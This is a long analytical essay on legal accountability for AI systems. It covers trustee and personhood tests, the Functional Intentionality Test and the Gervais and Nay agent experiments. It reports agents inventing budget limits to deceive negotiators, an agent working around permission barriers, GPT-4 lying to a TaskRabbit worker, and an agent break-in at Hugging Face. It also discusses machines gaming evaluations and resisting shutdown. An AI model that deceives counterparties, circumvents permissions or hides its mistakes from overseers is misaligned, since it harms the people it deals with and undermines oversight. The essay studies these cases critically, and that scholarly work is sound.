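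Marcos describes a lawyer who shoots a colleague in a quarrel and then turns out to be a bioengineered humanoid with a mind just like a person's. He argues that acquitting it only because it was not human would be prejudice in favour of our own species. If the law excuses young children because they lack capacity, then having capacity should count in favour of holding someone accountable, whether or not they are human.

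Some scholars would put accountability before testing. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, notes that many propose making AI systems legal persons first, so that whatever directly caused the harm can be held liable. Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, argued that unattended machines could bear duties as "incomplete" legal persons without having rights. He took his definition of a legal person as whatever bears rights and duties from the philosopher John Dewey.

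But Dewey added that molecules and trees don't qualify, because they would behave the same way whether or not the law gave them duties. An ordinary cash machine seems to be in the same position. If making it liable changes anything, it is because the bank's staff hear about the judgment, understand the duty and repair the machine. An AI system that could read about a new duty and change its own conduct would be different.

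### A machine that manages other people's money

Solum made the question practical by asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee. A trustee holds property and must manage it for the benefit of others, on terms set by the person who created the trust. Trustees must answer for breaking their duties, so the example is about accountability as well as legal status.

He imagines the AI taking over a trustee's work in three stages. At first it places orders, pays beneficiaries and files tax returns while a human trustee makes the investment decisions. Later it invests better than people do, settlors tell their trustees to follow its advice, and one person nominally runs thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor names the program itself as trustee to save the human trustee's fee.

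One objection is that a program could not pay for its mistakes or be punished. Solum answers that insurance could cover the mistakes, and that it might cost less for an AI than for a human trustee. Punishment is harder, because insurance may not cover intentional wrongdoing and nobody can jail a program. He replies that the system he has in mind could not steal, so there would be nothing to deter. He doubts that punishing a program makes sense if the aim is instead to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson. In a footnote he allows that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, perhaps by obtaining inside information from other AIs, and this exception has become the most important case since the Hugging Face break-in.

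The other objection is that trustees need judgment, because no set of instructions covers everything. Circumstances change, beneficiaries' interests conflict, and someone may sue. Solum warns against romanticising human trustees, who often make bad decisions in litigation. He still requires a general-purpose trustee to respond to novel situations, make judgments that need a sense of fairness, and take the complex legal decisions that fall to a client in a lawsuit. He sees no way to start an AI on easy cases under existing American law, which has no category of limited trustee, so anyone who may run a simple trust may also run the most complicated one. The law could create such a category, with a human in reserve, but he would not allow an AI to serve if it left the trust without a capable decision-maker whenever someone sued.

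For this purpose, he thinks the legal question should be "Can an AI do the job?", regardless of whether the AI has an inner mental life. The Chinese Room argument would therefore be irrelevant.

### When the stock exchange closes

Solum asks what such a system should do if it is told to invest in securities traded on the New York Stock Exchange and the exchange ceases to exist. A few invented details show how much competence the answer takes. Suppose the trust pays its income to the settlor's widow for life and then its capital to his nephew.

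The trustee must first find out what has happened. Prices have stopped arriving, but the cause could equally be a broken connection. A competent trustee would check another source before acting, and a tester could see from the system's log whether it did so and how long it took. Speed also matters legally, because trustees have a duty to recognise important changes they could reasonably discover.

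Next the system has to work out what the instruction was for. Read literally, the terms now rule out every new investment. The settlor presumably named the exchange because he wanted widely traded shares that would be easy to sell. The Second Restatement of Trusts, a standard summary of American trust law, has a similar example, in which a settlor directs a trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds and a revolution then makes them worthless. Solum imagines an AI that keeps buying them because it mistakes the low prices for bargains. A tester could check for the same mistake by offering the system shares in bankrupt companies at a tenth of last week's price.

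A trustee who knows what the settlor wanted may still not be free to act on it. The law can permit or require a trustee to depart from the terms when an unforeseen change would defeat the purpose of the trust, but in the Russian example the instruction not to buy comes from a court. The trustee's best first step is therefore probably to keep the money somewhere safe and ask a court for directions. A tester who scored the system only on investment returns would miss this restraint, or even penalise it.

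Meanwhile the widow's income may have stopped. The trustee could support her out of capital, at the nephew's expense, or leave her short of money. It must treat them both impartially, and no formula gives the right payment. A tester could ask several experienced trustees to agree on a reasonable range beforehand, then check whether the system's payment falls inside it.

One good run would prove little, so the tester should repeat the case from a fresh start, change the names, list the nephew before the widow, and see whether the payment stays about the same. The test should also include similar-looking cases that call for a different response, such as an exchange that closes for a public holiday or changes its name, because a system that goes to court over every holiday is no more competent than one that never notices the closure in the original case. The details would have to be new, since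 Solum's examples have been in print for decades and the system may have seen them.

Solum expected that an interrogator in a Turing test could quickly expose an incompetent AI by asking it about such a case as a hypothetical. That seems too optimistic, since an AI that answers well may still decide badly.

Watching what the system does would test common sense and consistency well, but decision-awareness only partly. For example, when a trustee has to choose which beneficiary to pay, courts usually let the choice stand if the trustee acted in good faith. Good faith depends on the trustee's reasons, which the payment alone doesn't show.

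### Tests for rights

Solum thought the inner life of an AI would matter for a separate question, whether it should have constitutional rights for its own sake. Two later proposals are also mainly about rights, although people often cite such tests in debates about liability.

In 2011 Hubbard, in *Do Androids Dream?*, imagined a university's computer system announcing that it is a person and refusing to be property. It offers the university 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Hubbard would let such a system own itself if its behaviour showed three capacities:

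- It can interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication, at an ordinary human level.
- It has a sense of being a self and cares about achieving a plan for its life.
- It can live in a community with other persons, based at least on mutual self-interest.

For the second capacity, Hubbard requires a machine to care about its own survival and about some purpose beyond it. A thermostat does not qualify, because it has a goal but doesn't care whether the room gets warm. The purpose beyond survival can be modest. Hubbard borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who solves mathematical problems for a living but whose real pleasure is counting blades of grass. A machine that enjoyed something similar would have enough of a life plan. It would not need to feel jealousy or deep sorrow, because Hubbard thinks it would be arbitrary to demand these just because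 humans have them.

Passing the test would create a presumption in favour of self-ownership, which a very good independent reason could override, such as the risk that machines would replace humans as the dominant species. But the test would be a poor guide to accountability. A machine could have all three capacities and still be a reckless trustee, just as many people with vivid plans for their lives manage money badly.

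Osborne (2021), in *Personhood for Synthetic Beings*, builds on Hubbard but is more concerned with timing. He wants lawmakers to settle the test before anyone builds a machine that could pass it. This would give designers a target, and it might prevent later conflict and spare such machines the long struggle for equal rights that women and minorities have faced. His test requires intelligence (verbal, adaptive and moral), social interactivity, self-consciousness and a substantive personality. Only non-organic candidates would take it, so no human could lose personhood by failing.

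Legislatures have good reason to draft the rules early, because if they wait for the first serious candidate, they will be writing rules for a particular company's product. But once the rules are published, developers will know what to imitate. A company could train a system to show individuality and creativity without making its decisions any better.

Osborne also raises the problem of how to count machines, which matters more for accountability than for rights. A human being is normally one mind in one body, but a single computer can run two operating systems at once, one program can control several machines, and software can move between machines. He would treat a system as a single unit if it has a substantive personality of its own. That criterion doesn't help much with the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents. A court that wanted to hold the AI accountable would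 have to decide whether that meant one agent, the whole group or the model they ran on, and it might learn little about the others by testing one.

### Liability by degrees

Marcos makes liability depend on how conscious the system is. He distinguishes four kinds of consciousness: feeling, such as the sting of a pain; reasoning; deliberation, in which a mental state is available to guide action; and introspection, or awareness of one's own state. Deliberation and introspection come closest to decision-awareness. Marcos thinks reasoning, deliberation and introspection are all closely connected to liability, but he doesn't say which kind of consciousness matters most for it.

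Marcos would generally have liability increase with consciousness, much as adults bear more liability than children. He would also set a threshold, exempting apes and octopuses even if they proved to have higher forms of consciousness. He mentions Phi as a possible measure of consciousness, though he says it is unclear whether it is a satisfactory one. Phi is a number from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, and is meant to capture the information in a whole system's organisation beyond what its parts contain. In one early experiment, researchers estimated Phi for a software system while it read short documents and while it guided a robot through a conversation, and reported that the values varied in sensible ways.

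He is right to be cautious, because under this theory even a simple system can be slightly conscious, and a high score would not show that a system had understood a law or could obey it. Courts don't grade adults this way either. A thief who reflects deeply on his own mental states is no more liable than one who never does. In Marcos's own argument, the man in the bar differs from the elephant because he has what Hart calls capacity-responsibility, and consciousness may be an unreliable sign of that.

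| | Who would judge | What a pass would bring | Common sense | Consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solum's trustee | Not settled | Power to act as a trustee, with a trustee's duties and liability | Central, because the job includes unforeseen events | Not a separate condition, but easy to add |
| Hubbard | Left open | A presumptive right to self-ownership | Only as part of dealing with the world and other persons | A coherent life plan, but no repeated cases |
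| Osborne | Whoever applies criteria that the law has fixed in advance | Legal personhood, with options up to full civil rights | Partly, under adaptive intelligence | Not on his list |
| Marcos | A court, perhaps with help from a measuring instrument | Liability in proportion to consciousness | Not directly | Not directly |

### Is a sense of self any easier to verify?

A critic could reply that these conditions make the problem harder. People want a test because they can't tell whether a machine understands what it is doing, and a sense of self is at least as hard to detect.

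Hubbard tries to avoid the problem by looking only at behaviour, without saying what self-consciousness is. This worked better as a thought experiment in 2011 than it would as a test now, because language models trained on human writing would probably talk convincingly about their hopes whether or not they had any. Solum had already pointed out in 1992 that it would be easy to write a program that demanded its emancipation under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Hubbard also wants the machine to carry out the plan it describes, but a developer can give an agent a long-term project and tell it to call the project its own.

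Solum imagined the dispute in court. The AI testifies that it is conscious. Its owner's lawyer argues that it is a zombie, a machine that only acts as if it were aware, and the AI's lawyer replies, much as Turing did, that the same could be said of anyone's neighbour. Solum expected the jurors' everyday experience of AIs to influence them heavily. If so, the verdict might depend on how much people liked the chatbots of the time. He accepted that behaviour is good but not conclusive evidence of consciousness, and thought the evidence would be much stronger if the processes behind the behaviour also resembled those of the human mind. That comparison needs a well-confirmed theory of how the mind works, which he said did not yet exist.

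The objection therefore seriously weakens the arguments of Hubbard, Osborne and Marcos. It does less damage to the original argument about capacity, which requires only that someone can understand a rule and act on it. A tester can test for that ability without looking for a self. If the tester gives the trustee system a new rule against investing in tobacco, they can check whether its orders change, whether it asks about a company that makes only cigarette filters, and whether it still obeys when tobacco shares are soaring. They can then withdraw the rule and see whether the old behaviour returns. A system that passed many such checks would meet Dewey's condition, because giving it a duty would change what it did. However, it might behave well only because it recognises a test, and Searle would deny that it understands anything.

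A sense of self is harder to leave out if accountability includes punishment. Threats deter people because people care what happens to them. A court could order a developer to reprogram a faulty trustee without asking whether it cares about anything, but that would be closer to a repair than a punishment. If a machine cared about its own survival, as Hubbard requires, a court would have something to threaten, but the machine would also have a reason to resist being shut down and to hide evidence of its mistakes. A careful developer would try to leave that concern out, and the system would then fail Hubbard's test however well it managed the widow's money.

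## The case for measuring machine intent while holding people accountable

Many lawyers want to know how purposeful a machine's behaviour is, even though they have no wish to put it on trial. They are interested in functional intent, meaning behaviour organised around a goal, judged from outside and with no claim about consciousness. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent gives a supplier a false budget limit. If this was a random error, the company might reasonably say that it had no warning. It has a much weaker excuse if the agent invents a limit whenever doing so gets a lower price, because testing would have revealed the pattern. On this view, testers examine the machine to help decide which people or companies should answer for what it did.

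### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that there is a responsibility gap wherever liability depends on intention, because current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. They propose two remedies that courts already apply to people and companies. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care, regardless of intention. Some roles carry a higher duty, which a company would still owe if it used an AI in the role. For example, a company that used an AI as a trustee would owe the beneficiaries as much care as a human trustee would, because nobody should be able to lower their duties by replacing a person with software.

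Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. A user asks a language model to list someone's crimes, and the model makes some up. An American public figure who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for either state of mind in a language model. They would treat the model as a possibly defective product and examine how its designers chose the training data, filtered the output, tested for false accusations and warned users.

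One reason the law considers people's actual states of mind is to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to prove that the defendant understood that his words were threatening. Without that rule, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what they may say. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

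This works well for compensation but is less convincing for crime, because people, not the software, would go to prison. If a prosecutor could prove a breach of the hacking statute by showing that OpenAI's engineers had been careless, the engineers would lose the protection that the word "knowingly" gives every other defendant, even though their liberty matters just as much.

Even the presumption about foreseeable consequences requires someone to find out what a system tends to do.

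### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to measure this. They argue that how purposefully a system behaves depends on choices its developers make, such as whether it keeps memories between sessions, how far ahead it plans and how freely it may use tools. Developers could therefore turn purposefulness down where the risks are high, but only if they could measure it. The proposed measure is the Functional Intentionality Test, or FIT, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

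- purpose: keeping to a stable objective
- foresight: anticipating later consequences
- volition: starting things without a prompt
- temporal commitment: persisting over time and through disturbances
- coherence: choosing steps that fit the goal and one another

These come from criteria that courts and philosophers have long used to infer what people intend from what they do. Testers would give the system planning problems and tasks with several steps, then interrupt it or change the conditions. A system that returns to its plan after an interruption scores higher for temporal commitment. The overall score is a plain average:

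$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

A score below 1.0 puts a system at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Systems at the bottom mostly react to what users type, while those at levels 3 and 4 pursue goals persistently and on their own initiative. Chiappetta and Mahari want people to supervise systems at higher levels more closely, and they think developers should not let a system reach the top level by default.

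They illustrate the test with an imaginary system that drafts commercial contracts for a lawyer. It proposes clauses, revises them over several drafts and suggests negotiating positions with little supervision. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3, without scoring the five dimensions separately. The system might add a clause that exposes the client to new liabilities, and nobody could trace the change to a particular human decision. At this level they would require the lawyer to approve key clauses, restrict the changes the system can make by itself, and limit how much it carries over from one draft to the next.

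The example sits on the boundary between two levels. If raters use whole numbers, five 3s put the system at level 3, but changing one 3 to a 2 lowers the average to 2.8 and the system to level 2. It therefore matters a good deal whether different raters would give the same scores, which Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has yet established. They call FIT "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark" and describe the cut-offs as provisional. They also warn that a system might simulate purposefulness during the test. Developers would probably be more tempted to make a system seem less purposeful, since a low score brings lighter supervision.

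### What the average hides

An average lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. Here are two invented systems.

| | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Temporal commitment | Coherence | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| System B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |

A and B both reach level 3, and B has the higher average score although it foresees nothing. B might be a contract drafter that pursues the client's aims through twenty drafts but never considers what happens if the other side fails to pay. In tests of human capacity, one failed ability is enough for a finding of incapacity, however strong the others are. Taking the lowest score instead of the average would give A a 3 and B a 0.

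The averaging makes more sense given that Chiappetta and Mahari designed FIT to show how much supervision a system needs, and a tireless system with no foresight needs a lot. B could never reach level 4 anyway, because that level requires 18 of the 20 possible points, which rules out a score below 2 on any dimension. Chiappetta and Mahari also consider the dimensions separately when they choose safeguards. For a system with high volition and temporal commitment but limited foresight, they suggest restricting long tasks and tool use that the system initiates itself.

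But more foresight still raises the score, even though it can make a system more careful. If B learned to anticipate consequences perfectly, its score would rise to 4.0 and it would need closer supervision. If a developer limited how far ahead A could plan, which Chiappetta and Mahari mention as a way to reduce foresight, A's score would fall. With no foresight at all, A would average 2.4 and drop to level 2, so the developer would get lighter supervision by making the system less careful. This is partly reasonable, because a system with more foresight may also be better at evading its supervisors. But a court should not treat a high FIT score as evidence that a system is fit to make decisions.

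### Fifty attempts to build a server

*The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 white paper by Gervais and Nay from Stanford's centre for legal informatics, tests whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent in people. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), for example, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The Virginia court judged his intent by what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer, not by what he privately meant. Criminal courts likewise infer purpose from conduct, especially when someone keeps pursuing the same end and changes method after each setback.

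In the first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server that checks users' identities. The experiment then broke the agent's working environment in stages. Software packages were missing, the agent lacked permission to use certain files, another program occupied the network port it needed, and its settings became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of these failures varied at random over fifty trials. There were five measures:

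- strategy diversity: the number of distinct approaches in each trial
- recovery success rate: the share of trials in which the agent reached its objective despite the failures
- persistence index: attempts before giving up, relative to the opportunities available
- obstacle acknowledgment: how often the agent mentioned earlier failures when it changed its plan
- goal drift rate: the share of trials in which it switched to a related but different objective

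The agent showed no goal drift. Even when it gave up, it explained that the environment had blocked it and did not substitute an easier task. It rarely repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure were present than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because small fixes were hopeless, so the agent abandoned its tools and started again with a new design, sometimes in a different programming language. In some of the trials where it gave up, it had still written complete code that the broken environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare this with the criminal law of attempts, under which a person can intend a crime that circumstances make impossible.

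The result is suggestive, but the evidence is limited. The white paper does not name the model or give figures for most of the other measures, and zero cases in fifty trials is compatible with a true drift rate of nearly 6%. The agent also had only one assigned objective, with no competing one that could have caused drift.

### Does persistence show competence?

Persistence is better evidence of purpose than of competence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also persistent, but a competent person in their place would have recognised that breaking in was forbidden. The server experiment could not distinguish persistence from this kind of competence, because it treated permission errors as obstacles to overcome. In ordinary work, a permission error may mean that a colleague set up a folder wrongly or that someone locked it on purpose.

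The same doubt applies to the agent's resourcefulness. Under the most severe conditions, it sometimes wrote its own cryptographic code, which Gervais and Nay count as a sign of autonomy. But security engineers generally advise against doing that, particularly for a server that has to keep intruders out.

A better experiment would include both accidental obstacles and prohibitions. In half the trials the folder would be locked by mistake, and in the other half a notice would say that its owner had locked it deliberately. A merely purposeful agent would work around the lock every time. A competent agent would do so only when the lock was a mistake, and would otherwise obey the notice and report that it could not finish.

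### Two agents negotiate a licence

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions with varied starting conditions. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a list of tactics. Gervais and Nay tracked new contract terms, concessions, temporary departures from the instructions, the number of rounds to agreement, and how close each deal came to the best available for both sides.

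Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents wrote terms that were not in their instructions. They also misled each other by inventing budget limits and cost constraints.

The bluffing looks purposeful, because it served the agents' objectives and nobody had told them to do it. It could also be imitation, since models learn from a great deal of text in which negotiators bluff. A tester could separate the two explanations by making bluffs work against the agents' objectives, for example by letting the seller inspect the buyer's accounts, and seeing whether the agents stop bluffing. The explanation may matter little to the party who was misled. In American law, someone who authorises a human agent to negotiate is generally responsible for misrepresentations the agent makes within that authority, and Gervais and Nay would treat a company that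 uses an AI negotiator in the same way.

The perfect record of agreement may not be a good sign either, because a competent buyer sometimes walks away, and other companies could easily exploit an agent that always signs.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that both experiments took place in controlled conditions, tested only some aspects of autonomy and persistence, and do not represent all AI systems. The experiments also do not show consciousness, moral agency or legal personhood. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay see this as further evidence of how far AI systems now act without direction. It is also a reason for people to repeat the work and check the scoring.

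### From the machine's purpose to a person's fault

Results like these are legally useful mainly because developers can learn from them how their agents behave, which is probably the best argument for measuring machine intent. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Once a company knows that its agents work around obstacles and deceive the other side, releasing one into finance or healthcare without safeguards starts to look reckless. Gervais and Nay add that a company could not escape liability by declining to run such tests, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. OpenAI could call the Hugging Face break-in unexpected, but the next company whose agents do the same thing will have a harder time making that claim.

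To keep the argument away from personhood, Gervais and Nay separate three layers of analysis: status, meaning legal personhood; attribution; and governance, the practical machinery of liability rules, regulation and insurance. They think courts can deal with attribution and leave status alone, and they suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- autonomy and initiative: how far the system's actions went beyond what people had told it to do
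- goal persistence: whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing its objective
- inducement of reliance: whether its designers built it to win trust or emotional attachment
- opacity: whether anyone, including its developers, can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- deployment context: whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people, such as children

Only autonomy and persistence are strong evidence of how purposeful the system is. Reliance and context mostly concern people's choices about it. Opacity is an odd factor to count in favour of intent, since a court that cannot reconstruct a system's behaviour will struggle to say what it was aiming at. Gervais and Nay include it because victims would otherwise have to prove what nobody can. The factors have no weights or threshold, and the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial.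 In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026), a commentary by lawyers in private practice, Lee, Ryan and colleagues find the factors helpful for organising a case but note that they are not yet a recognised legal test.

Gervais and Nay cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) as proof that courts can already reason this way. A fourteen-year-old boy had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. According to the complaint, he withdrew from other people, and the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he told it he was thinking of suicide. He died by suicide shortly afterwards. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its output was protected speech. A federal court in Florida dismissed some claims and let others proceed. Mukherjee and Chang report that the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that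 the output was speech, and distinguished what the chatbot said from how the company had designed it, including its humanlike mannerisms and the lack of age checks.

The ruling only slightly supports measuring machine intent. The court decided which claims could go ahead, not whether the defendants were liable, and Lee and colleagues note that it adopted no general doctrine of artificial intentionality. The surviving claims were about the product's design and what the defendants could have foreseen, so the judge, like the tribunal in *Moffatt*, did not have to decide how purposeful the chatbot was.

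California has dealt with part of the problem through a law, AB 316, signed in October 2025. It prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues stress that defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and how to divide the blame. Evidence of what a system tends to do would help resolve arguments about foreseeability.

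### Looking for fault in the design

Mukherjee and Chang propose looking for evidence of human fault in the AI system itself. Their method, Operational Agency, uses three of the system's features as proxies for what a court would normally look for in a person.

| Feature of the system | Proxy for | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The objective the developer trained it to pursue, and the data used to fine-tune it |
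| Predictive processing | Foresight | Warnings and risk scores in its logs, and knowledge in its training data |
| Safety architecture | The standard of care | Filters, approval steps and testing, compared with safer designs that were available |

In the hypothetical CreatorBot example, the developer rewarded the system for gathering data quickly and gave legal checks lower priority. The logs show that the system flagged a high probability of copyright infringement and carried on, and its only safeguard is a list of known pirate sites. All of this suggests that the developer is responsible. A user who innocently asked for a report on market trends bears little blame, but one who told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions bears a lot.

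Their most interesting real case is the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A price-fixing claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, requires an agreement between competitors, and here the landlords had left pricing to a shared program. According to the US government's complaint of August 2024, the landlords gave RealPage confidential lease and occupancy data and adopted recommended rents that were higher than competition would have allowed.

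Mukherjee and Chang judge intent by the software's purpose, which the complaint describes as replacing "competition with coordination". On foresight, they infer that RealPage knew the arrangement was anti-competitive, because the software's predictions relied on private data that competing landlords could not lawfully have exchanged directly. On care, the controls allegedly discouraged independent pricing by requiring landlords to justify departing from a recommendation and sending disagreements to a RealPage "pricing advisor". These are allegations, but a federal court let the main private claims proceed in 2023 and gave preliminary approval in November 2025 to settlements worth $141.8 million with 27 landlords.

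Foresight is the weakest of the three proxies. In RealPage, what the company's staff knew about the flow of data matters much more than the software's ability to predict rents. Mukherjee and Chang also argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of a risk that its training data reflects. But training data drawn from much of the internet includes discussions of almost every risk, so nearly any harm would count as foreseeable.

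A logged warning is much better evidence, because it shows the system identified a particular danger before the harm happened. But companies might respond by logging less. Mukherjee and Chang partly guard against this by also counting risks that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse conclusions about companies that cannot reconstruct what their systems did.

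Operational Agency is designed so that a court would find no one at fault for a harm if nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did and its safeguards were sound. The victim would then have to rely on something like the mandatory insurance or compensation funds that Gervais and Nay suggest.

### Is this personhood by another name?

Gervais and Nay argue that a court can find that an AI agent intended to deceive a supplier without treating the agent as a legal person. Legal personhood brings many consequences at once, while attributing intent serves one purpose at a time. A finding of intent that helps establish liability for a defective product does not supply the guilty mind for a crime, let the system make contracts for itself, or give it rights.

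Their main reply is that a human or a company must still answer for what the machine does. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court treated a recommendation algorithm's choice of videos as TikTok's own expressive activity, so the algorithm's behaviour, which mattered a great deal, counted against the company. Mukherjee and Chang similarly contrast corporate personhood, which can shield the people behind a company, with a "permeable" legal fiction that lets a court look through the machine to the people who made the choices.

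The law on dangerous animals suggests that courts can consider evidence of a machine's intent while holding people accountable. Keepers are strictly liable for harm done by an animal they know is abnormally dangerous. A court may use evidence of a dog's habit of attacking postmen to decide what the owner knew, without treating the dog as a person or as guilty of anything.

The legal reply is convincing, but there is a practical danger. A company might welcome a finding that its agent formed its own plan, because jurors who hear that the agent "intended" the harm may conclude that the company did not. Gervais and Nay, by contrast, think people escape blame more easily when the law ignores the machine's behaviour, because each person can then point to the machine's autonomy. Courts could reduce the danger by describing what a system reliably does and avoiding the word "intent" where they can.

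Some politicians want real personhood for AI. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The writer Yuval Noah Harari replied by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with AI agents. In her paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, however, act without legal status, and sometimes nobody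 can identify a responsible human behind them.

That last possibility is a problem for attribution as well as for personhood. Gervais and Nay assume that an AI system's conduct always leads back to design choices by an identifiable person or company. Lopez's imagined agent, which pays for its own server, might not meet that condition. If nobody could trace who built or released the agent, a court could establish how purposefully it behaved and still have no one to hold accountable.

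## Two cases against making accountability depend on a test

Most of the writers discussed so far see some use in examining the machine, even when they want people to answer for what it does. Others argue, for opposite reasons, that a machine's accountability should not depend on passing a test. One camp holds that no test of behaviour could show that a machine decides anything, so no machine could qualify. The other holds that legislators could give AI systems duties without testing them, as they have long done with companies.

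### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *A Basis for Human Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Computation*, discusses how GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a TaskRabbit worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. He calls the instruction to get the CAPTCHA solved, which a human gave, a type 1 action. He calls the lie a type 2 action because nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, although the experimenters had hinted that the worker could solve the puzzle. If type 2 actions are the machine's own, it seems that the machine should be held accountable for them.

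He argues that they are not, using a thought experiment he calls the Start Button Problem. Someone presses a start button in a fully automated car factory, and the robots assemble, paint and test a car with no further help. They cannot stop until they have finished the car or failed. Usually the process works as planned, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the result. One day a part is missing, and the robots build a substitute from other parts instead of halting. The finished car works but differs from the design.

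Calderonio says that when the robots adapted, they were only carrying out a program that included adapting from the start, not making a decision. Nothing happens in the factory until someone presses the button, and pressing it also sets the purpose, which is to make a car. He thinks an action has to express a purpose of one's own, so he doesn't count a type 2 action as an action, only as a way of carrying out a purpose that a person supplied. On this view, no behavioural test could show the robots to be agents, because however cleverly they improvised, they would still be carrying out someone else's purpose.

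His answer is the same for more general machines. A factory that could build anything would still need someone to tell it what to build, and a self-driving car needs someone to give it a destination.

Employees pose an obvious difficulty for this argument. A shop assistant works when her manager tells her to and sells what the manager has stocked. If she invents a lie to close a sale, the lie is her own act, even though her manager gave her the goal of selling. So an action isn't mere execution just because its purpose came from someone else.

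Calderonio answers that she could have refused. He points to Italian law on workplace safety, under which a manager can delegate a function only if the other person accepts it. A program cannot accept a task because it cannot decline one, so pressing the button activates the machine but does not delegate anything to it. When one person forces another to act, responsibility stays with the person who used force, and he thinks a machine is always in the position of the person being forced.

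But AI systems do decline tasks. In his own 2023 experiment, ChatGPT refused to write a meme that it had written a few exchanges earlier. He replies that such a refusal only applies criteria that programmers chose, and that even a machine built to disobey at random would express its programmer's will. The same argument seems to apply to people. The shop assistant got her scruples from parents, teachers and a temperament she didn't choose, but people still treat her refusal to lie as her own act.

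He also says that people can override their impulses and change their purposes. This may well be the right difference, but then his argument depends on the ability to revise a purpose, and the start button adds little to it. A tester could look for that ability by giving an agent a bookkeeping job, letting it find out halfway through that the accounts serve a fraud, and seeing whether it stops. If Calderonio would treat every possible result as more execution, then no observation could count against his view, and the factory example is only an illustration of it.

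Agents that start tasks unprompted are even harder to fit into this picture. Suppose someone installs a home assistant, and eight months later it notices a slow internet connection and starts repairing it overnight. The owner started the system by installing it, but had no repair in mind at the time. Calderonio could say that people still gave it the general purpose of being useful. But that purpose determines very little about what the system does, much as "serve the client" determines little about what a lawyer does.

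His practical conclusions are more moderate than his theory. The operator who presses the button does not have to answer for everything that follows. An operator who forgot to supply the missing part was careless, but one who took reasonable precautions is not responsible if an animal stole the part after the robots had started. He admits that these ordinary categories fail when nobody intended or could foresee the outcome. In those cases he would ask whether it was reasonable to give the task to an unpredictable system, and he would not hand critical decisions in courts or healthcare to AI. This approach is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose, and it works whether or not the machine is an agent.

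In a footnote, he acknowledges that GPT-4o partly generated the factory example and asks whether he is its only author. Under his theory, he should be the only author because he typed the prompt.

### A stove and an atom

Melnikova and Surov (2023), in *Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence from Quantum-Theoretic Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion by way of physics. They start from three criteria for legal capacity:

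- understanding: grasping and retaining facts
- appreciation: attaching a personal meaning to the facts, which people show by giving rational reasons for their decisions
- autonomy: making free and independent decisions

Melnikova and Surov say that common-law countries such as Britain and the United States rely mainly on understanding and appreciation, while civil-law countries, including most of mainland Europe, also require autonomy. They apply these criteria to a smart home for people with dementia. When a resident turns on the stove, forgets the time and goes to bed, the system analyses sound, video and other sensor data and turns the stove off. They think the system meets the understanding criterion because it collects and stores information, and that a judge might also find appreciation because its analysis looks like reasoning. It fails on autonomy because an algorithm prescribes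 what it does. A common-law court might therefore grant the smart home legal capacity when a civil-law court would not, and they want science to resolve the conflict.

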